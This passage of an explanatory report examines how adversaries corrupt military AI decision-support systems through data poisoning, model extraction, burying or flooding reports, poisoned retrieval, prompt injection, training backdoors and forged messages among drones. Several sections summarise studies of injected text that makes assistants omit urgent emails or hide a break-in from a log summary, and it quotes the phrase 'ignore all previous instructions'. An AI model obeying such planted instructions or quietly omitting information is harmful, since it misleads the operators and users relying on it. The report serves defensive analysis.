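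The possibility of an attack also makes agreement between sources weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that one enemy controls all three sources and makes them report vehicles whether or not any are there. The probability that all three report vehicles is then 0.9 × 0.8³ + 0.1, or 0.56, if vehicles are there, and 0.9 × 0.2³ + 0.1, or 0.11, if they are not. Three matching reports therefore multiply the odds that vehicles are there by about 5.2, which gives a probability of 37 percent. Even a small chance of a common attacker removes most of the benefit of having three sources, so whether the sources share a network or a supplier matters more than how many there are.

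### Theft and extraction

An enemy who steals data can use it to make later deception more effective. Stolen reports show what the army believes, so the enemy can write a forgery that fits those beliefs. Stolen training images show what a vision model has and hasn't learned to recognise. If none of them show vehicles in snow, the enemy knows to move its vehicles when it snows.

Some of this data can leak from the model itself. The Modern War Institute at West Point uses a hypothetical system for recognising armoured vehicles to illustrate such attacks, which it calls reverse engineering and inference. In reverse engineering, the attacker sends a model many inputs and uses the outputs to train a copy. In membership inference, the attacker tests whether a particular item was in the training data. Models often give higher confidence scores to examples they were trained on, so an unusually high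 score for a photograph of a secret vehicle could reveal that the model's owner already had pictures of it. In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct what the training examples looked like.

Language models can also repeat their training text word for word. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages from GPT-2, an early language model, including people's names and phone numbers. In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that a larger model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, had memorised some books almost in full. If an army fine-tunes a model on secret reports, anyone who can question the model may be able to recover parts of them, whatever their clearance. Developers can limit this by adding carefully measured noise during training, a method called differential privacy, but this usually makes the model less accurate.

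An enemy can also learn a lot from data that wasn't stolen from the military. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that personal data in commercial models can contribute to military surveillance and targeting despite limits on computing power or on the release of model files.

### Will armies corrupt each other's data?

Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that as armed forces rely more on AI to analyse large amounts of data, their enemies gain an opportunity to corrupt that data as a strategy. They write that the United States, Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI decision-support systems, and that even Iran has reportedly used commercial models to find and target American bases. They also warn of consequences for civilian uses of data.

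Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used double agents, fake radio traffic and dummy equipment to persuade German intelligence that the main invasion would come near Calais. German analysts thought they had several sources that agreed, but the Allies controlled them all. Software that automatically merges reports gives an enemy a reason to try the same method, especially if the US military's AI platforms "are only as good as their inputs", as *Anchoring Intelligence* (Krohley, 2025) puts it.

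The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, published in 2025, proposes that the United States covertly poison its rivals' AI and prepare for them to do the same. Attackers could plausibly get the access they need, since Pentagon testers who broke into weapon systems could change or delete data.

The evidence is weaker for poisoned training data. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the think tank IAPS, lists data poisoning among failures that researchers have seen in experiments and that could plausibly affect military systems. Breaking Defense relays a warning that an adversary might target the military's own training data. This evidence shows that the attack is possible, but not that any army has carried it out.

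An attacker would also have to plant corrupted training data months or years before they needed the effect, and they usually couldn't check whether it had worked. Poisoned public data could end up in their own side's models too. A false record in a source that a system consults takes effect at once, and an intruder can choose when to insert it. The prediction is therefore more convincing for these records than for training data.

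### The Minab school strike

The Minab school strike shows how much harm bad data can do even when no attacker has corrupted it. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. A wall had gone up between the two by 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. The school was active on social media and had its own website.

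Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch at the site, according to Pentagon investigators' findings that American media reported in September and the Chinese broadcaster CCTV relayed. American intelligence analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, so the site was still classified as a military facility seven years later. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, describes the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures.

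AI's role in the strike is disputed. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that the investigation found AI-assisted targeting had contributed to it. According to CCTV, some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it. In March, sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had blamed people. These accounts overlap, because relying on Maven for a check that Palantir says the software doesn't perform is a human error.

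Accounts also differ on what the planners knew. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the targeting platform itself contained such alerts. Ignoring an alert is a different failure from nobody seeing the note, although both could have happened. An alert could have shown that the information was old, but only the note recorded what had changed at the site. Connecting the databases would have given planners the note but would not have made them act on an alert.

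Shrivastav's *Minab School Strike* cites a Bloomberg investigation that also blamed a rushed targeting process and deep cuts to the teams that protect civilians. It reported that more than 150 people were killed, including at least 123 children, while UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168 dead.

Much of this account comes from unnamed officials. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon publish its findings on the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Days later, CNN's sources said military leaders had held off on ordering the standard review of the intelligence behind the strike (Egypt Independent, 2026, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). While the findings remain unpublished, outsiders can't establish how much each failure contributed.

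Without forging any records, an enemy could exploit the same weakness by keeping a correction out of the database that planners consult.

### Provenance, signatures and screening

Provenance, the record of where data came from and who has changed it, is the best remedy for false agreement between reports. If each report carries an identifier for the original observation, the decision-support system can detect that the drone's report, the brigade's summary and the ally's map symbol share one origin, and count them once. Intelligence services often hide their sources, even from allies, which makes shared origins harder to trace. They could use a random identifier that shows two reports have the same origin without revealing the source, but this only works if everyone who summarises or copies a report passes the identifier on.

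A digital signature shows whether a file or record has changed since it was signed. The sender's software computes a short fingerprint of the data and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature, which fails if even one pixel or letter has changed. This check would catch a swapped model file or an edited drone report, but not a poisoned image that a contractor signed in good faith or a forgery signed with a stolen key. Signatures on individual records also don't reveal whether a record is missing, so the database needs numbered entries or a log that nobody can rewrite, where a deletion would leave a gap.

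These measures would not have corrected the entry for Minab, which could have been years out of date even with a valid signature and a complete history. Each record also needs the date when someone last checked that it was still accurate, and planners need a rule against using records whose last check is too old.

Screening data for poisoned items before training makes an attack harder, even if the filter misses some. If an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents in the training set and the filter catches 99 percent of them, the attacker has to plant 25,000, which people are more likely to notice. But this assumes that each poisoned document has the same chance of getting through, and an attacker who finds a kind that the filter misses can plant only that kind. Hu and colleagues also point out that their most effective poison read like ordinary text, which leaves a filter little to detect.

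Experiments by Clarke and colleagues suggest that screening a supplier's data on its own can also miss a backdoor. An army might train a small model on the data, find nothing wrong and add the data to its own clean images. The backdoor could form only when a model is trained on the combined data. Developers therefore need to test that final model as well as each part of the data separately, although a test of the final model can still miss a trigger that nobody thinks to try.

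The main official advice on these problems is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published in May 2025 with partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers risks from data suppliers, maliciously modified data and data drift, meaning gradual changes in the data a model receives. It recommends tracking provenance, using fingerprints and signatures to detect changes, encrypting data, restricting access to it and deleting it securely.

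This advice works best against tampering that happens after someone has collected and approved the data, and most of it relies on established security methods that armies can adopt now. It gives less protection against data that was false from the start, because a signature can't show whether an observation is true. The agencies published it five months before the 250-document study, so an organisation that follows it should not assume that a large training set will protect it. The guidance is not binding, so its effect depends on whether armies require the contractors who collect and label their data to follow it.

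## How can an attack change which information a system treats as relevant?

An operator never sees most of what a decision-support system receives. An enemy can therefore mislead the operator by keeping one true report off the screen, even if everything shown there is accurate. For example, a drone may spot vehicles by a bridge, label them correctly and send an intact report, but the software then ranks the report too low for anyone to read.

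### The value of information

Decision theorists measure a report's relevance by its value of information, the expected gain from choosing after seeing the report rather than before. The engineer Ronald Howard set out the idea in 1966. As a formula, it is

V = average over r of [ max over a of E(u(a, w) | r) ] − max over a of E(u(a, w))

Here a is an action (such as crossing the bridge or waiting), w is the true state of the world, u(a, w) is how well the action turns out in that state, and r is the report's contents. E is an average weighted by probability. The last term is the best result the operator can expect by choosing now. The first term is the best result they can expect by choosing after reading the report, averaged over its possible contents because nobody knows them in advance.

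Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of armoured vehicles at the bridge. Driving the convoy into them loses 100 points, and holding it back loses 20 points whether they are there or not. Without a report, crossing loses 10 points on average, so the operator crosses. The drone reports vehicles 80 percent of the time if they are there and 20 percent of the time if they aren't. If it reports vehicles, their probability rises to 31 percent, and the operator holds the convoy. If it reports none, the probability falls to about 3 percent, and the convoy crosses. With the drone's report, the average loss is 7.2 points, so the report is worth 2.8 points.

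If holding the convoy carried a 40-point penalty, the operator would cross regardless of what the drone reported, and the report would have no value. Relevance therefore depends on the decision as well as on the report's accuracy.

The calculation assumes that the operator knows how often the drone is wrong. If an enemy makes the drone report an empty bridge whenever vehicles are there, and the operator still trusts it, the average loss rises to 13.6 points, which is higher than it would be without the drone.

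Software rarely calculates the value of information in full, because that requires estimating how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. It usually ranks reports by a simpler score, such as how well they match a search or how close a threat is to a planned route. An attacker can change a report's score without changing how much the report matters.

### Burying a true report

Suppose 200 reports arrive and the operator has time to read only the 10 that a classifier scores highest. The report of a real threat scores 0.90, and the tenth-best of the other 199 scores 0.85, so the operator sees the threat report. If an attacker lowers its score by 0.06, to 0.84, at least ten reports rank above it and the operator doesn't see it. The classifier still labels the report correctly, because it labels anything above 0.5 as a threat. To change the label, the attacker would have to lower the score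 by at least 0.40, almost seven times as much.

Testers who check only the labels would find nothing wrong, so they also need to measure how often real threats reach the part of the list that people read. Some attacks that seem to fail may succeed by that measure. For example, the roof patch that lowered one detector's score for a car from 0.66 to 0.55 did not hide the car, but the same drop could take a vehicle off an operator's list.

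### Flooding the list

An enemy can also leave the true report alone and add decoys that rank above it. If four reports already score more than 0.90, six decoys that score 0.91 will fill the remaining places and push the true report down to eleventh.

Flooding requires some idea of what the system treats as urgent, but no access to its software. The enemy could drive empty trucks towards several bridges, or post false sightings on social media if the system monitors it. A decoy works even if a careful check exposes it, because the check uses up the operator's time. If the operator has time to check only 10 of 40 reports, and cannot tell the one real threat from the 39 decoys before checking, they have a one-in-four chance of finding it.

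Flooding is easier to notice than burial because the decoys appear on the operator's screen. An operator who sees a sudden rush of urgent reports may realize that something is wrong but still not know which report is real.

### Thresholds and priorities

Many programs store their thresholds and priorities in settings separate from the model. An intruder who can edit these settings could raise the score needed for an alert or give less weight to reports from one district. Checking the model file's fingerprint would not reveal the change.

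The intruder could also alter the data that makes a report relevant. If the intruder changes the timetable so that the convoy is due tomorrow instead of in an hour, the report of vehicles by the bridge drops down the list, even though the report itself is unchanged.

A system can also learn the wrong priorities without an attacker. IAPS gives the example of a system that favours easily confirmed, low-value targets because its overseers accidentally rewarded this during training. An enemy that noticed this could protect its most valuable equipment by making it hard to confirm as a target.

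Priorities also determine which data a system collects next. *LLM-Enabled In-Context Learning for Data Collection Scheduling in UAV-assisted Sensor Networks*, a 2025 paper, describes an attack on a language model that schedules a drone's data collection from ground sensors. A misleading prompt makes the model prioritise sensors that the attacker has compromised. Uncompromised sensors might have the right information, but the drone would collect it late or not at all.

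### Poisoned retrieval

When a language model searches a store of documents before answering a question, it receives only the few that the search ranks highest. An enemy who can add documents to the store must therefore get a planted one ranked among those few to influence the answer.

Planting one document per question can be enough to make a system give the attacker's answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested two versions of such an attack on four OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations. The models gave the attacker's answer to 85 to 97 percent of a set of general-knowledge questions.

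Adding a second ranker seemed at first to solve the problem. The first ranker compares rough numerical summaries of the question and each document. The second reads the question and document together, which is slower but more accurate, and reorders the best candidates. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, found that a second ranker trained only on ordinary documents stopped most older attacks. They then designed attacks to get past it:

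| Attack | Success with one ranker | Success with two rankers |
|---|---|---|
| Most effective older attack on one ranker | 86% | 3% |
| New attack without access to the second ranker | 92% | 63% |
| New attack with access to the second ranker | 82% | 72% |

These figures are for a small, 8-billion-parameter language model answering general-knowledge questions. For each question, the researchers planted five documents in the store, and the model received five documents in total. With two rankers, the new attack with access filled about four of the five places on average. The model answered only 10 percent of questions correctly, compared with 37 percent without an attack. This is flooding on a small scale, because the genuine documents were still in the store but rarely reached the model.

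A single planted document still succeeded 59 percent of the time. One additional defence cut the success rate of the five-document attack from 72 to 48 percent, but answers took five times as long.

### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker plants text that contains an instruction, with or without a false claim. The attack works because a language model receives the user's request and the documents as one sequence of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those planted in the documents.

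*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts at prompt injection against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. To succeed, an attacker usually had to cause a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the model's reply.

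One of the 41 scenarios was an attack on what an assistant treats as relevant. A user asked the assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing email contained instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user received a summary that looked normal but omitted the most important item. A similar instruction in a captured document could make an analyst's assistant, such as one on GenAI.mil, omit a report.

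Attacks were easier in the contest than they would usually be in practice, because the attackers could see the conversation before writing the injection and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. However, even a 0.5 percent success rate means one success in 200 attempts on average, and an enemy can automate the attempts.

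Newer models resist known attacks better, but a test with weak attacks can make them look safer than they are. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write injections, starting with easier targets and moving to harder ones. Within ten tries, it succeeded in 93.8 percent of cases against GPT-5.6-Luna and 45 percent against GPT-5.6-Terra. Two earlier automated methods scored zero against both. The trained model also succeeded in 47 percent of cases against GPT-6-Luna, which it had not trained against. The tasks involved shopping, software development and daily life.

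*Poisoning the Watchtower*, a 2026 study of cyber defence, is closer to military work. The researchers planted text in the logs that a language model reads to help investigate break-ins. A successful attack could make the model omit the break-in from its summary or recommend no action on a confirmed attack. One method succeeded 96 percent of the time when the model summarised logs with no defence against the planted text.

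In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), text injected into industrial documents achieved the attacker's goal in 65 percent of 3,000 trials. Attempts to falsify content worked best, with a success rate of 97 percent in predictive maintenance, where software estimates when a machine will need repair. A similar attack on military maintenance software could lead an army to ground a working drone or fly a faulty one.

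### Agents that act through tools

An agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by sending messages or changing records. A common safeguard restricts it to a fixed list of actions. This prevents it from inventing a dangerous action, but the attacker may want one already on the list, such as "mark as low priority".

In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) tested Jev, a model that can only choose from a list of actions. Across 510 cases, it chose the attacker's action 1.8 percent of the time. This rose to 3.5 percent when the attacker could see Jev's probability for each action and use it to revise the text. Including the phrase "ignore all previous instructions" weakened the attack.

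Most of the successes came when the safe action scored only slightly higher than the attacker's, or when the attacker controlled most of what Jev read. The attack worked in about 17 of the 42 cases that met these conditions, but in only 1 of the other 468. Close decisions are therefore a serious weakness despite the low average success rate, just as a drop of 0.06 can remove a report from the operator's list. Systems should also avoid showing exact scores to anyone who can submit text.

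### Learned control policies

A control policy is a rule that turns what a machine observes into its next action. Many robots and drones learn one by trial and error in simulation. An attacker can alter the observations, as in the attacks on vision models, but because a policy acts repeatedly, the attacker can also choose when to alter them. In 2017, Yen-Chen Lin and colleagues attacked policies that played Atari games. They interfered only when the choice of action mattered most, about a quarter as often as a constant attack would, and did as much damage.

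An enemy may be able to mislead a system through its own behaviour, without tampering with the system's observations, because that behaviour is part of what the system observes. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that they had trained a program to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in over 97 percent of games. The attacking program lost to amateurs, but it led KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences and found that new attacks could beat all of them. A reconnaissance drone could have a similar weakness. If its policy strongly favours following moving vehicles, one truck driving away from the bridge might be enough to draw it away.

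In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), injected text made simulated household robots controlled by language models do the attacker's task instead of their own in 34 of 40 runs. The robots did both tasks in another five runs and never resisted the attack. In one task, they never managed to put a mug in its place, even after returning to their original instructions. These results are better evidence about prompt injection than about policies learned by trial and error, and the household tasks were far simpler than flying a patrol.

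### A test with military decisions

None of these experiments used a military task, but *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did. It tested nine language models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Each model recommended a course of action, which received a score from 0 to 1 for its choice of targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops. The researchers then removed some of the facts or replaced them with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources.

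The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 with full information. It scored 0.74 with 40 percent of the facts missing, but only 0.48 when the same share was contradictory. The models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the contradiction. When information about terrain and civilians was missing but troop numbers remained, they often just compared those numbers. An enemy could therefore change what a model bases its advice on by deleting selected facts.

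Li and colleagues chose the facts at random, so this was not a deliberate attack. An enemy who contradicted only the facts with the highest value of information could probably do similar damage with fewer changes. The exact scores are uncertain because the three language models that judged the answers were also among the nine tested. They used checklists that military law experts helped write, which reduces but doesn't remove this problem.

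### Does the system make the choice before the person does?

Armies often present a human decision as a safeguard against errors in decision-support systems. IAPS objects that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". In its example, software combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of harm to civilians. An analyst chooses from the list, and the software then proposes ways to strike. Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, likewise concludes that human agency "is not displaced, but it is conditioned", because the systems shape what commanders see and which courses of action seem feasible.

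Human staffs have always filtered information for commanders, but a commander can ask a staff officer what they left out, and different headquarters have different officers. When many headquarters use the same ranking software, one fault can hide the same report from all of them.

Human approval protects better against false reports than against omitted ones, because a person can reject a bad target on the list but cannot evaluate one that never appeared. Neither IAPS nor Watson measures how often a different list would have changed a commander's decision, so the size of the effect is unknown.

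### Pfaff's measures of fit

In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) proposes judging how well the whole arrangement of people, software, data and procedures fits its environment. Testing the model's accuracy is still useful when there is an answer to check, such as whether an object is a tank. But nobody can check a prediction of enemy intent in advance, and even the outcome may not show whether it was sound, because a plan may fail despite being the best available or succeed while relying on a chance correlation.

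Pfaff groups the measures under three kinds of fit:

| Kind of fit | What it covers | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | How well the system shows the situation | Fidelity; efficiency and survivability; scalability and flexibility; anomaly and trend detection; uncertainty representation; intelligibility |
| Inferential | How well it supports plausible explanations | Plausibility; coherence; contextual fit; action-guiding value |
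| Output and adaptive | How good its decisions are and whether they improve | Output quality; feedback responsiveness; reassessment capacity |

Commanders and their staff would score these measures in every decision cycle and watch how they change. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a shorter commentary, says the purpose is to notice when the system's understanding begins to drift from its surroundings.

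For anomaly detection, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of real anomalies that the system finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example with 200 reports, the attack doesn't change the classifier's F1 score, because the label is still correct. If staff instead measured recall over the 10 reports that the operator reads, the missing threat would lower it. This is a good reason to assess the whole arrangement, although staff could detect the drop in recall only after finding out that they had missed a threat.

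Some of the measures could also favour deceptive reports, because a forged report that matches what the staff already believe would score well for coherence, while a true but surprising one might score badly. For example, the false evidence pointing to Calais before the Normandy landings was coherent. Pfaff partly addresses this by asking staff to compare competing explanations. In the monograph's opening example, software flags armoured vehicles with unusual spacing, and soldiers ask whether the formation is a feint or is protecting something valuable. They then look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support one explanation or the other.

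The proposal is an untested design framework. Pfaff gives no general threshold for passing and accepts that staff can fully judge a decision only after carrying it out. An enemy who corrupts the feedback could also make a poor fit look good. The measures are most useful as a list of things to test alongside the model's accuracy.

### Random checks of low-ranked reports

An operator can look for buried reports by reading a few lower-ranked ones at random. Suppose they read the top eight reports and two random ones from the remaining 192. The chance of finding a particular buried report is about 1 percent. If they pick the two at random from the 20 reports just below the top eight, the chance rises to 10 percent, provided the buried report is among those 20. It often will be, because an attacker who makes the smallest change that pushes a report out of the top eight leaves it just below them.

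A 10 percent chance of finding a buried report gives little protection to a single convoy. But if the enemy buries one report in every list, the operator will more likely than not have found at least one after seven lists. Finding a serious threat in fifteenth place would justify investigating the ranking software. The drawback is that the operator no longer automatically sees the ninth and tenth reports, which are usually more relevant than those below them.

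### Separate rankers

The two rankers in Yang and colleagues' tests work one after the other, so a document has to pass both. This helps to keep planted documents out, but it also means that either ranker can drop a true report. To keep true reports from being buried, two rankers should work side by side, each supplying five of the operator's ten reports. An attacker would then have to lower a report's score in both, because flooding one ranker fills only half the list.

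This works only if the rankers have different weaknesses. On one set of questions, Yang and colleagues' attack succeeded 73 percent of the time against the ranker they had optimised it for, and 66 percent of the time against another. Buying two text rankers from different suppliers may therefore add little protection. Pairing a text ranker with one that ranks reports by the position and movement of the vehicles would probably help more, because an enemy would have to falsify both kinds of data.

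### Keeping instructions apart from data

Developers try to prevent prompt injection by marking outside text as data and training models not to obey instructions in it. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, the average success rate of attacks fell from 27 percent without a defence to 17 percent with a structured prompt, and to 12 percent under the strongest defence. Attackers in Dziemian and colleagues' contest also succeeded against Meta's SecAlign, one of the 13 models included, even though its developers had trained it specifically to ignore injected instructions.

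A stricter approach is to plan the agent's steps before it reads any outside text. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues built a system that makes the plan from the user's request alone, so a document cannot add a step, though false information in the document can still affect the result.

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested attacks on language-model agents that trade shares. Injected instructions changed the agent's decision 14 percent of the time, while false news changed it 62 percent of the time. Perfectly separating instructions from data would not have stopped the false news, because the agent's job was to act on news. In some cases, removing a named source or an urgent label from the false story reduced its success rate from 100 percent to zero, although the claim was the same.

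The effect also depended on what the agent was about to do. A set of fake market indicators succeeded 91 percent of the time when the agent was about to hold its shares, but 12 percent when it was about to buy. An enemy who knows what an operator is inclined to do could likewise choose more effective false information.

A larger model did not solve the problem. False factual claims succeeded 93 percent of the time against GPT-4o, and GPT-5 did no better. How the agents were organised mattered more. The attack succeeded 9 percent of the time when several agents reported to one that made the final decision, compared with 74 percent when the agents debated as equals. These results come from trading, so an army would need to repeat the test with its own reports before relying on that arrangement.

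Wang and Saxena point out that a filter cannot tell a good forgery from genuine news by looking only at a story's content. To verify a report about the bridge, the system needs to check the report's source or send the drone back for another look.

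## What happens when the links between machines are blocked, tapped or forged?

Machines that share what they sense can cover more ground than any one of them alone. If five drones watch the roads around a bridge, each can warn the others about vehicles outside their view. But each drone relies on reports it can't check with its own camera, and an enemy can block those reports, read them or send false ones.

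Blocking the links between drones makes their shared data unavailable. Each drone still has its own readings, but its information about everywhere else goes out of date. It also can't determine whether the enemy has jammed a silent drone or shot it down.

An enemy that reads the links breaches confidentiality and learns what the whole group can and cannot see. If no drone is watching the northern road, the enemy can send its vehicles that way. Ahmad, Dharmadasa and colleagues (2021), in *A Review on C3I Systems' Security*, call the Allies' breaking of the Enigma cipher one of the main reasons for Germany's defeat in the Second World War. Many historians would consider that too strong, but Enigma is the best-known case of an army losing by trusting links that its enemy could read. Encryption hides a message's contents, but the enemy can still detect the transmission and locate the sender.

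Sending false messages violates integrity, and in a group the error spreads. A false report of vehicles to the south could draw all five drones away from the bridge, even though nobody has tampered with their cameras or software.

### Forged messages and captured members

Authentication lets a receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. Digital signatures are one way to do this. Another common method gives all the drones the same secret key, which their software uses to add a short code to each message and to check the codes on incoming messages. An enemy without the key can't produce a valid code but can record a genuine message and resend it later, so each message also needs a timestamp or serial number.

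Authentication codes made with a shared key stop outsiders from forging messages, but they don't stop a genuine member of the group from sending false ones. If the enemy captures a working drone or infects its software, the drone can report "no vehicles" with a valid code. It can also impersonate any of the other drones, because the code proves only that the sender holds the group's key. Giving each drone its own key for digital signatures prevents the impersonation, but a captured or infected drone can still send false reports under its own identity.

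The army can cancel a captured drone's key once it knows about the capture. The cancellation then has to reach every other drone, and an enemy can delay it by jamming the links. Keys that expire after each mission limit the damage even if nobody notices the capture.

### Five drones and one false count

Suppose the five drones count the vehicles near the bridge and report 9, 10, 10, 11 and 100, and the enemy controls the drone that reported 100. The mean is 140/5 = 28, almost three times the true number, while the median (the middle value when the reports are sorted) is 10.

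A less obvious lie also works against the mean. The four honest counts add up to 40, so the captured drone can produce any mean M by reporting 5M − 40. To raise the mean to a believable 12, it reports 20. The median stays at 10 whatever the captured drone reports. It fails only when the enemy controls a majority:

| Captured drones | Counts | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 10, 10, 11, 100 | 28 | 10 |
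| 2 | 9, 10, 10, 100, 100 | 45.8 | 10 |
| 3 | 9, 10, 100, 100, 100 | 63.8 | 100 |

Using the median also discards a genuine report from a drone that has seen something the others missed. If trees block the view of four drones and the fifth sees ten vehicles, the median is zero. Software that uses the median should therefore still show the operator any unusual report.

### Why unsigned messages need 3f + 1 members

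The median protects the group only if every drone calculates it from the same numbers, and a captured drone can send different drones different numbers. The same problem affects voting. Suppose the drones vote on whether the bridge is clear, and two honest drones vote "clear" while two vote "blocked". The captured drone sends "clear" to the first pair and "blocked" to the second. Each pair then counts a three-to-two majority for its own view, so the two pairs reach opposite conclusions.

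The drones could compare the messages they received, but the captured drone can lie about those too. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), the classic analysis, describes generals trying to agree on a plan by messenger when some of them are traitors. It proves that if messages are unsigned and up to f members may lie in any way, honest members can be sure of agreeing only if the group has at least 3f + 1 members.

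The case of three drones, one of which sends false messages, shows why. Drone A sends a report to B and C, which then forward what they received to each other. Suppose B receives "clear" from A, but C reports that A sent it "blocked". Either C's message is false, or A sent two different reports. B receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to act the same way in both. If C's message is false, B should act on A's report, so B must act on "clear" in both cases. By the same reasoning, C must act on whatever A sent it. When A sends two different reports, B therefore acts on "clear" and C on "blocked".

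The impossibility result for three drones with one liar extends to larger groups. If some method let six members tolerate two liars, three drones could each run the software of two members and use the method to tolerate one liar, which is impossible. The same argument shows that no group of 3f or fewer members can tolerate f liars.

Adding a fourth drone solves the problem if only one drone sends false reports. A sends its report to B, C and D, which relay what they received to one another and take the majority. If A is reliable, each reliable receiver has at least two correct copies and at most one false one. If A is the drone sending false reports, the three receivers are reliable, so they end up with the same three reports and reach the same conclusion.

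A group needs seven drones to tolerate two that send false messages, so the group of five can tolerate only one. Tolerating two also takes many more messages. With the method Lamport and colleagues describe, sharing one report takes 9 messages among four drones and 156 among seven, which is a heavy load for a radio network that is being jammed.

### What signatures change

If A signs its reports, B can show C the signed "clear" and C can show B the signed "blocked". Both then know A sent conflicting reports and can fall back on a default the group agreed on beforehand. Neither can invent a report from A, because neither can forge its signature. Lamport and colleagues proved that, with signatures, the honest members can agree no matter how many others send false reports.

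However, the drones can still agree on a wrong answer. If the enemy controls three of the five drones, signatures ensure that both honest drones have the same list, 9, 10, 100, 100 and 100, and both conclude that there are 100 vehicles. To get a reasonable count as well as agreement, the group still needs an honest majority, or 2f + 1 members for f liars. With two liars, signatures reduce the required group size from seven to five.

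Lamport and colleagues were less worried about close votes because, they argued, a few traitors can change a majority decision only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and neither decision is then a bad one. That is reasonable if the generals are voting on a plan, but drones reporting whether a bridge is clear can be wrong. If two honest drones see vehicles on the bridge and two don't, one captured drone's report can determine whether the convoy drives into those vehicles.

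### Applying the result to a swarm

A swarm is a large group of machines that coordinate with each other instead of each following an operator. It only partly meets the theorem's assumptions. The proofs assume that every message arrives and that a receiver can tell when one is missing. Jamming breaks the first assumption. If messages are unsigned, the other drones can't distinguish a blocked link from a faulty drone, so each blocked link may reduce the number of actual liars the swarm can tolerate.

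Drones in a swarm are often too far apart to reach every other member directly, so they relay messages for each other. If the messages are signed, the honest drones can still agree as long as a chain of honest drones connects them. When the drones are linked in a single line, a captured drone in the middle can break that chain by not passing messages on. A layout with several routes between any two drones prevents this, but the drones must stay closer together and transmit more.

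Estimating f is also hard. The theorem suits cases where an enemy captures drones one at a time. But drones in a swarm usually run the same software, so one flaw could let an intruder infect them all, just as one spoofer can mislead every satellite receiver on a drone.

### Attacks on joint training

Machines can also share what they learn. In federated learning, each drone trains its copy of a model on its own video and sends only the resulting changes in the parameters. A coordinator averages the changes and sends the updated model to every drone. This saves bandwidth and keeps raw video off the network, but the average is vulnerable to the same attack as the mean in the counting example.

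Suppose ten drones train a shared model by averaging the changes they each propose, and nine of them propose raising a parameter by 0.1. The enemy controls the tenth and wants to lower the parameter by 0.5, so it has that drone report a change of −5.9. The average is then (0.9 − 5.9)/10 = −0.5. In 2017, Peva Blanchard and colleagues proved that no fixed weighted average can withstand even one such participant. In 2018, Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that one participant could plant a backdoor in the shared model in a single round of training.

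Taking the median of each parameter would reject the −5.9. If only one drone had filmed a new type of vehicle, the median would also reject much of what that drone learned, although sharing such discoveries is a main reason to train together. An attacker can also avoid extreme values. In 2019, Gilad Baruch and colleagues defeated several defences of this kind by making small changes to many parameters, keeping each within the normal spread of values from honest participants.

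In 2022, however, Virat Shejwalkar and colleagues found that simple defences work well in commercial systems with very large numbers of participants, such as phones, where an attacker can realistically control only a tiny share. The finding is less reassuring for an army, because one captured drone in a group of ten is already 10 percent of the participants. Signatures don't solve the problem, since a captured drone can sign its changes like any other member. All these findings come from experiments and proofs, not from attacks on military models.

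### Predator video in Iraq

In December 2008, US forces in Iraq captured a Shiite militant whose laptop held recorded video from American Predator drones. They found more on other laptops in July 2009, and the story became public that December. Lawrence Journal-World's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy video feeds* reports that fighters used commercial programs, some costing as little as $25.95, to pick up the drones' unencrypted video. A defence official also mentioned at least one case in Afghanistan.

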